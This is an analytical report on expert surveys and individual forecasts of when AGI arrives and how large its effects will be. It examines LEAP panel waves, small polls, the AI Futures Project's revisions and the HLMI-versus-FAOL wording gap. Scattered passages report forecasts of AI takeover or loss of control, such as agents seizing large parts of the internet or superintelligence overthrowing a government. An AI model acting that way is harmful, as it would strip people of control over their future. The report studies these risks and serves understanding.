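In the first survey wave, in the summer of 2025, the institute gave respondents three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but people still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs. Under moderate progress, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. Under rapid progress, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months, and household robots can wash dishes and fix plumbing. The institute told respondents to consider what AI could do, not how widely people would use it.

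Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. But the institute had asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. In November 2025 a critic pointed out that the paper presented these predictions of a future poll's results as probabilities of the scenarios.

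The two can differ a great deal. Let p be a forecaster's probability that progress will be rapid, a the share of panelists who would say so if it were, and b the share who would say so if it were not. The forecaster's best estimate of the poll result is then

ap + b(1 − p)

If every panelist would choose the right description, a forecaster's answer equals their probability of rapid progress. If instead 80% of panelists would recognise rapid progress when it had happened and 10% would choose "rapid" when it hadn't, an answer of 23% corresponds to a probability of about 19%. If only 60% would recognise rapid progress and nobody would choose "rapid" wrongly, the same answer corresponds to about 38%. A forecaster who rules out rapid progress but expects 23% of panelists to overestimate progress and choose "rapid" also answers 23%.

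The original reading has some merit. Murphy and colleagues printed the full question in an appendix, and their main text said that the forecasts concerned what panelists would say in 2030. They also described the scenarios in enough detail that one might hope the panelists would nearly agree by then, and if they all agreed, the predicted share would be a probability. But one respondent who thought rapid progress likely wrote that opinion would stay divided whatever AI could do, because it would be remarkably good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at closely related ones.

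The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and changed the paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal had discussed the error with the institute and published a detailed explanation of it. Copies of the uncorrected paper still circulate, and anyone who quotes "a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030" is repeating the mistake.

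The corrected question still has problems. Panelists in 2030 will have to choose the closest of three descriptions, so someone who sees less progress than the slow scenario describes must still choose "slow". Murphy and colleagues called that scenario a plateau near current levels, although it includes robots that load the dishwasher in some homes. The institute also told respondents that 40% of the panel were computer scientists and 10% economists, but among the 339 experts who eventually took part, the shares were 22% and 20%. The mismatch matters more here than it would in most questions because respondents were predicting this panel's answers.

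### The AGI forecast of spring 2026

The institute asked about AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
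- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same article describes the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Respondents presumably used the two detailed conditions, which the institute presents as its definition.

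Respondents first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. Respondents then forecast when this would happen, assuming it did, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also answered 80% but gave a slightly earlier year, 2047, for the 50% chance. Superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group on this question, and they also expected AI that can reliably do eight-hour software tasks sooner than the experts did.

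AIMultiple, a technology research firm, reports that 205 experts, 52 superforecasters and 601 members of the public responded to the eighth wave. The first two counts must be incomplete, because they total 257, while the institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both this wave and the first. The lower figures may cover a single question.

As with the disputed question, the outcome here depends on what panelists will say. But respondents gave the probability of a yes-or-no event, a majority of panelists agreeing, so the 80% is a probability, though only of agreement. A machine could meet the definition for years before most panelists accepted that it did, and the forecast dates would then be later than the respondents' dates for the machine itself. The panel could also be too easily impressed and agree too early. And if AGI led to a disaster that ended the panel, the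 correct forecast would be "no" even though AGI had arrived.

The years 2039, 2050 and 2065 are conditional on panelists agreeing before 2100. Multiplying the probability attached to each year by 80% gives the overall chance.

| By | Chance if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the overall chance by 2050 is 40%, and it reaches 50% later. An overall 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), so linear interpolation puts the date in 2057. A smooth curve would probably reach 62.5% a little earlier, because the conditional probability accumulates more slowly over time. Its second quarter takes 11 years, the third 15 and the last 35. The institute's heading, that experts have a median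 forecast of AGI "by 2050", omits the condition.

Even 2057 is only approximate, because it combines the medians of two questions, which may come from different people. For example, one expert might give a 95% chance that a majority will agree before 2100, and if so a 10% chance that it will happen by 2050. A second might give 80% and 90%, and a third 30% and 50%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances by 2050 are 9.5%, 72% and 15%, so the median overall chance is 15%. Multiplying the medians would give the right answer if the experts ranked in the same order on both questions. That is plausible as an approximation, since a person who expects AGI soon will usually also think it likely to come at all, so the late 2050s are a fair summary.

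The proper method is to multiply each person's two answers and then take the median of the products. The Forecasting Research Institute did the equivalent in its ninth wave, covered in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). To find the share of total catastrophic risk that experts attribute to AI, it calculated each respondent's ratio and then took the median.

LEAP's date for AGI is surprisingly late, about 15 years after the one in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, in which the aggregate forecast for HLMI reached 50% in 2042. The definitions alone should make LEAP's date earlier, because HLMI is by far the harder milestone. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and a tenth of the other tasks, and it allows five times the human cost. LEAP's respondents also answered some 16 months later, after a period of fast progress.

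Several differences between the surveys could contribute to the gap. LEAP includes economists and policy specialists, though they differ little from its computer scientists on other questions. Its respondents allowed for the time a majority might take to be convinced. AI Impacts averaged whole curves while the institute took medians, and HLMI respondents assumed that nothing would seriously disrupt science. None of these obviously accounts for a 15-year gap in the wrong direction. Nobody has put both questions to the same people, and until somebody does, it would be unwise to treat either date as the expert view.

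### Expected impact by 2040

The institute also asks directly about effects on society, using a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver modelled on the Richter scale. A level 7 technology is the most important of its decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, and level 10 is an event on the scale of the rise of humans. Respondents divide 100% probability among the levels that AI might reach by the end of 2040.

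In the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave similar figures of 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Levels 9 and 10 together are close to this report's definition of transformative AI, so experts on average gave transformative AI about a 35% chance by 2040.

The institute had asked the panel the same question in the summer of 2025. Murphy and colleagues reported then that experts gave a 63% chance to level 8 or above and a 32% chance to level 9 or above. Nine months later, the figures were 70% and 35%, so a little under half of the seven-point increase went to the two highest levels.

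The panel design let the institute follow individuals. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. The experts' average rose only slightly, but some participants changed their answers substantially in both directions. About three quarters ended within one level of their first answer, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The share of experts who considered level 8, "technology of the century", the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%, so the experts also converged somewhat on that level.

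Experts gave a 35% chance to an impact of level 9 or above by 2040 and a 20% chance to AGI by 2039. Part of the gap arises because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians. The rest may be because some experts expect AI to transform society before it can match professionals at nearly all non-physical work, or before most panelists agree that it can. The impact figures also have a weakness that the AGI figures don't share, which is that no prize depends on their accuracy. When the institute introduced the scale, it told respondents that it would never score this question because the levels are inherently subjective.

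### Risk and growth if progress is rapid

The institute has published two later waves, neither of which focused on dates. In the ninth, in May and June 2026, respondents estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, first on the assumption that AI progress to 2030 is slow and then that it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for experts:

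| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which fits the two later dates. By 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, though from a tiny base. Even in the rapid case, the figure for 2100 is below the 12% that AI specialists gave in the 2022 tournament without assuming rapid progress. The tournament's specialists were a small group, many of whom worked on catastrophic risk, so the difference in experts is a more likely explanation for the lower figure than a fall in concern. For a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gave a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%.

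Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about economic growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030. All the groups expected essentially no extra growth from slow progress and only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year from moderate progress. Forecasts were substantially higher for rapid progress, but only the AI specialists expected growth of more than 4% a year.

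Klement, who writes about investment, suspects that the specialists were partly promoting their own business. That explanation fits the industry half of the group better than the policy half. He also concludes that the groups largely agree the economic effect will be moderate at best, which is fair for the slow and moderate scenarios but less so for the rapid one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* puts growth in advanced economies over the past two decades at about 2% a year. Output doubles in 35 years at that rate and in 18 years at 4%.

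Still, 4% is very low for a world in which machines surpass the best human workers. One likely reason is that LEAP's rapid scenario, at least, describes what AI can do rather than how widely businesses use it, and adoption would barely have begun by 2030. Some LEAP panelists also pointed to bottlenecks. One compared the effect to a surge in world shipping, which would make any hold-up in the Suez or Panama Canal far more expensive. If AI makes research and office work abundant, growth depends on whatever is still scarce, such as energy, factories or permits.

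The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, has a longer horizon, which allows more time for adoption. If progress to 2030 is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. The central forecast for developing economies is close to 6%, about the rate they achieved in the 2000s. Some respondents thought that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close the usual route out of poverty for developing ones. These central forecasts are all far below the 15% that the 2022 tournament used as its threshold for explosive growth.

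An expert can hold this view and still assign a substantial chance to an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. British output grew by only one or two per cent a year during that revolution, and the changes to society took generations. A respondent who chooses level 9 may expect an equally deep transformation but not an economy that grows several times faster than it does now.

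## Small polls and forecasts by named people

Journalists often quote polls of a few dozen or a few hundred people, and forecasts by individual scientists, executives or writers. Both are quicker to produce than a mass survey. Many of those below date from the second half of 2026, so the respondents and forecasters knew of advances that came long after people answered the last AI Impacts survey.

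### Five recent polls

| Poll | Who answered | Results on timing | Results on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | 59 people at an invitation-only summit | Yes | Yes |
| Cybernews | 103 authors of AI papers | Yes | Yes |
| Institute for Security and Technology | 111 national security practitioners | Yes | Yes |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 350 foreign policy experts | No | No |
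| *Svenska Dagbladet* | 50 Nordic researchers and other experts | No | Yes |

The safety leaders were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 the organisers asked them for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Respondents had to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The 59 people who agreed to publication gave a median of 2033, and the middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036. The 2024 AI Impacts date for full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation, is 2098.

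The same people's median estimate was a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100, from any cause. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, partly because people understood the question differently. One respondent would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

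People who lead work on AI safety have mostly concluded already that dangerous AI is likely and fairly near, so their answers don't represent the views of AI researchers in general. One critic also said that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had recommended memos by prominent people who held those ideas before polling the attendees. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

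Cybernews surveyed its 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints, and 44% came from Europe. Playtech reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The median respondent therefore expected AGI between late 2029 and late 2031, somewhat earlier than the safety leaders' median. This is probably because Cybernews asked about intellectual tasks, while the safety leaders' question also covered physical work such as building and cutting hair.

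The other widely quoted result is that 52.4% think AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Two thirds of the sample also said that AGI exists or will exist within five years, so at least 19 of the 103 people held both views. The two views are consistent if those people expect the breakthrough soon, so the 52.4% is not the share who think AGI is far off. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, too wide to establish that a majority of researchers agree. Playtech describes who qualified for the poll but not how Cybernews chose or reached the respondents.

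A better-known poll has the same limitation. Fortune (2025) reported that over three quarters of the 475 respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, considered AGI unlikely to come from scaling up current approaches. They were judging a method, so someone who expects a different method to produce AGI by 2030 would have given the same answer.

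Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of the Cybernews respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. But 38% named human misuse as the greatest danger of the next ten years, and 20% named AI systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the third poll in the table, surveyed current and former officials, military officers and technical experts. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the work. Most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. Over half put the risk of a catastrophic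 loss of control at or above the level they found acceptable. That majority could include people who thought the risk was low, such as someone who would accept a risk of one in a thousand and estimated exactly that. The foreword presents the sample size as a protection against bias, but a larger sample reduces only random error and wouldn't correct the results if the people who agreed to take part were unusually worried.

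The largest of the five polls appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026), which presents predictions about politics in 2035 from people it describes only as foreign policy experts. More than 80% expected fragmented governance of AI, and only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep up with the technology. They split 46% to 54% on whether the ability to build the most advanced AI would stay with a few actors or spread to dozens. This poll has the least information about timelines of the five, and the council reports no date for AGI and no probability of catastrophe.

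The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked only how likely advanced AI is, before 2050, to cause human extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest answers, 60% to 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak. Still others said that too little is known for any estimate, so an average of the percentages would leave them out.

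An estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by a given date sets a minimum for the probability that AI capable of causing it will exist by then. The three professors must think it at least 60% likely that such AI will exist before 2050. But a colleague who answers 1% may expect such AI next year or never.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The members of the AI Futures Project have left an unusually full record of their individual forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the small group. It became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people.

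Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

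Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about 2^0.8. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold. At the low end, the same formula gives a speed-up due to AI of only 1.2-fold.

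Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the model was wrong, though the METR estimate could also be too high. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted the most important data, as the magazine Mother Jones points out. Later that month, OpenAI applied a similar measure to its own models and found only a small increase in the rate of progress.

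The November forecast was the latest of many revisions. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the years by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland saw a 50% chance of AGI. Some early entries were reconstructed from answers to related questions.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
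| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |

In 2026 both men moved their dates earlier again. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

Several newspapers misreported the later dates forecast in 2025 as the collapse of a confident prediction. The scenario's title refers to the year its authors had considered most likely, but the newspapers compared it with other kinds of figures, including Kokotajlo's new median. The most likely year can still be improbable. If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 85% chance that AGI arrives in another year or never. Kokotajlo himself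 was very uncertain. In January 2026 he gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2195.

According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group has assumed since August 2026 that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, a condition that headlines often omit. Earlier forecasts were unclear on this point. Some forecasters had made that assumption while the project's published notes implied the opposite, so the earlier and later forecasts are not strictly comparable. The condition matters more now that company leaders have called for slower progress. For example, a 20% chance of a slowdown that ruled out a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would reduce a 55% forecast to 44%, which is no longer "more likely than not".

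### Other forecasters

Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep making AI research more productive with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. Erdil accepts that such a feedback loop could compress ten years of progress into about six months, but he thinks there is too little evidence to expect it.

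Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He is the more cautious of the two in that debate, yet his date is two years before the latest AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and decades before the one for FAOL. A reader who takes a view halfway between the two men's will still expect full automation much sooner than the typical survey respondent does.

In 2025 he told Patel that AGI was about three decades away, and the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts his estimate for AI that drives substantial economic growth at 30 to 35 years or more. His forecast has since moved roughly 15 years earlier, though AGI, rapid growth and full automation are different events.

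Demis Hassabis, who recently moved from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in about 2030. He defines it as a system with every human cognitive ability, including the creativity to propose an important new conjecture as well as prove one. His date would presumably be earlier under the looser Cybernews definition.

Anthropic has predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside forecaster turned this into a testable claim and gave it about a 6% chance. Other statements from company leaders are harder to test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028,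 according to Shapira's *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction* (2026). A quarter of the Cybernews respondents think AI can already improve itself in this way, so they may well mean a weaker ability than Clark does.

In an interview with Patel on 16 November, Paul Christiano gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if development does not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano is a safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself.

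Other prominent people give only a chance of disaster. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of human extinction from AI within three decades at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI within the decade above 10%, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*. Like the Swedish answers, these estimates set only a minimum for the chance of powerful AI by those dates.

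Few public intellectuals outside AI have given both a date and a probability, but Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, has. In 2026 he gave a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would exist by 2027. One of his readers argued that he should therefore bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028. But Alexander expects adoption to lag, and gives only a 25% chance that the lag will be under three years. If the two estimates are independent, the chance of both is about 6%. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Erdil and Christiano, long stressed that current models lack basic learning abilities, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he says he expects superintelligence by 2030. Bill Gates warned in September 2026 that no government is ready for the changes AI will bring (quoted in The New Indian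 Express, *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*, 2026), but this isn't a forecast because he gave no date.

Sceptics rarely give dates either. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI, and thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, debated Kokotajlo in Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025). He regards AI as a "normal technology" that will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. His view allows for highly capable AI arriving early, so it conflicts with Kokotajlo's forecast less directly than the debate format suggests. Lovely recounts in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* that after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan declared the idea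 of imminent AGI effectively disproved. One disappointing release was weak evidence for such a strong conclusion, particularly given how fast AI advanced in the following year.

Some academics suspect that company leaders exaggerate for commercial reasons. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told Fortune that businesses had made big investments that "have to pay off". The suspicion is reasonable, but it explains some statements better than others. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him (Business Standard, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Executives who only wanted to attract investment would have little reason to ask for limits on their own products.

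### The limits of a list of names

A collection of named forecasts shows the range of opinions that informed people will defend in public and when particular people change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows forecasters who have published at least two dated forecasts with some measure of uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their AGI dates earlier. Nearly all who revised in 2025 moved their dates later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The pattern is approximate, because the author had to judge which definitions of AGI were similar enough, round the forecasts to four dates and guess some of the ranges.

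The same rules exclude anyone who thinks AGI is too distant or too vague to date, so LeCun's criticism of scaling would not qualify however many researchers share it. The distortion can be large even without formal rules. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 50 expect AGI within three years. Half of those 50 publish a forecast because they think the matter is urgent, but only 2% of the other 950 do. A complete list of published forecasts would then contain 25 people with short timelines and 19 with longer ones, making a view held by 5% of the field look like the majority view.

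The forecasts on a list are not independent of each other either. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median to a later date because an argument by Lifland and another colleague convinced him. Lifland attributes one of his own shifts partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. After the METR report, all the forecasters in the group moved their forecasts together, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to several. One well-known forecaster, commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then checked his numbers and found he was close to Lifland on both milestones. He admitted that his views were not very stable when he reflected on them.

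Paraphrasing introduces further errors. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, without sufficient safeguards, AI could become able to direct swarms of agents that take control of large parts of the internet. Business Today shortened this to a warning that AI agents could take over the internet within six months. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, described the median view in the AI Impacts survey as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the survey's question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which people could survive.

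## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Surveys that ask different people about different machines are hard to compare. The AI Impacts surveys allow a more reliable comparison because the organisers randomly assigned people within the same survey to different versions of the questions. As in a drug trial, random assignment makes large groups alike on average in knowledge, optimism and everything else. If one group gives much later dates than another, the difference must come from the version it received.

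### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts asked some participants when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive and others when full automation of labor (FAOL) would. In 2023, the aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for the 1,714 people asked about HLMI and in 2116 for the 774 asked about FAOL. A similar gap appears in every round of the survey.

| Survey held in | HLMI at 50% | FAOL at 50% | Gap | FAOL wait as a multiple of HLMI wait |
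|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap between the expected dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, the question about tasks) and full automation of labor (FAOL, the question about occupations) has nearly halved since 2022, but only because both dates have moved closer to the present. In each of the last three rounds, people asked about occupations expected to wait about four times as long as people asked about tasks. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved two years earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later.

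The definitions make this result very odd. HLMI requires machines that do "every task" better and more cheaply than people, while FAOL requires only that such machines could be built "for any occupation". A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, cutting, stitching and deciding what to do when an operation goes wrong. Machines that did every one of these tasks better and more cheaply than surgeons could do the surgeon's job. The same argument applies to every other job, so once HLMI exists, FAOL should exist too or be very close. On a strict reading, FAOL could even come first, because it requires only that the machines could be built.

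The chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but respondents gave FAOL a lower chance. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" is a very high bar and isn't limited to intellectual tasks. Many respondents may not have pictured anything so demanding.

Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap as a framing effect, meaning a change in answers caused by wording that should not matter. But they use the looser definition of HLMI from Müller and Bostrom's survey, which covers only most professions. This makes the gap look less strange than it is, because machines could plausibly reach that level decades before they could do every job better and more cheaply than people.

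Curve fitting isn't the cause either, because the gap is already there in the raw answers. Adamczewski gives these medians for 2023:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

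The size of the gap depends heavily on which probability one looks at. The 2023 aggregate forecasts reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL, only ten years apart. When Adamczewski reran the original method, they reached 20% in 2031 and 2051, 50% in 2047 and 2110, and 80% in 2110 and 2843. (His FAOL date for 50% differs slightly from the published 2116.)

The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) widens partly because a large cluster of FAOL respondents gave full automation almost no chance even by 2100. The average HLMI forecast for 2110 was 80%. If 37.5% of the FAOL group thought full automation would never happen and the rest answered exactly like the HLMI group, the average FAOL forecast for 2110 would be 0.625 × 80%, or 50%, which matches the actual figure. A minority of firm doubters could therefore explain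 the whole gap between the dates at which the two forecasts reach 50%. But the same mixture would put the FAOL forecast for 2051 at 31% or more, and the actual figure is 20%, so many of the other respondents must also have expected FAOL later than the HLMI group expected HLMI.

### Possible explanations

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that the organisers of the 2024 round found the cause no clearer. The random assignment shows that the differences between the two versions together change the answers, but because there are several differences, it can't show which ones are responsible.

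One possibility is that "all occupations" makes people think of the hardest job they know, while "every task" makes them think of generally capable machines. If so, respondents should give much later dates for HLMI when they first have to name the hardest task they can think of. Nobody seems to have tried this. AI Impacts does include a similar step for FAOL. Just before that question, it asks people to name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated and to estimate when that will happen.

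The series of questions before the one on full automation of labor (FAOL) could itself affect the answers. The FAOL group first gives dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation of their own choice. After that, they can't consistently date full automation earlier than the latest of the five. The group asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has no such check on its answers. If so, the FAOL dates are more carefully considered, and HLMI dates would move later if people had to work through examples. Researchers could easily test this by asking about FAOL without the series, or about HLMI after it. Until somebody does, the effect of the series can't be separated from the effect of the word "occupation".

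The HLMI version also has an extra condition, that science continues without major disruption, which should make its dates earlier. This can explain only a small part of the gap. Respondents put the chance by 2051 at a little over 50% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL. The condition alone would account for that difference only if they saw about a 60% chance that war, collapse or something similar would prevent full automation that would otherwise have arrived by then.

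Respondents may also take adoption and law into account, although they are told in both versions to consider only feasibility. "Full automation of labor" suggests an economy in which nobody has a job, and a person who imagines that economy will think of unions, licensing boards and customers who want a human. Some may conclude that society will never allow it, which would fit the large cluster of answers near zero for 2100. If this explanation is right, the delay should be long for surgeons and short for jobs that no law protects and that employers are eager to automate.

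In Grace and colleagues' forecasts, respondents also expect the AI researcher's job to become fully automatable only after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives, even though HLMI by definition covers every task an AI researcher does. Slow adoption is a poor explanation for this, because AI companies need no licence to replace their own researchers and have strong reasons to do it quickly. The idea that respondents picture some unusually hard occupation is also a poor explanation, because the question names the job.

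The dates for automating AI researchers' work came from the group asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), and the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) came from the other group, so each respondent may have been consistent. But the groups were random halves of the same profession and their aggregate dates contradict each other, so at least one of those dates would have to change if everyone thought both questions through. Respondents may overrate the difficulty of AI research because they know the job from the inside. It seems at least as likely, though, that those asked about machines doing "every task" did not check their date against their own daily work.

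If that is right, the HLMI date is a poor guide to when AI will be able to take over AI research, even though HLMI by definition includes that ability. This matters because many arguments about a rapid AI transition start from automated research.

Finally, respondents may have no settled view and may work out an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Only 7.6% of the 2023 participants said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. If respondents do answer this way, their answers should also change with features of the question unrelated to jobs or tasks, as they do when the question asks for years rather than probabilities (described below). But weakly held opinions alone don't explain why the wording shifted answers in the same direction in all four surveys. The most likely explanation therefore combines weakly held opinions with one or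 more of the cues above.

### The same event or two events

Adamczewski regards HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question, which people should in principle answer the same way. Bouchard goes further in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), attributing the 69-year gap to essentially just changing the word "tasks" to "occupations". That overstates what the experiment shows, because the questions also differed in the condition about science and the series of occupations.

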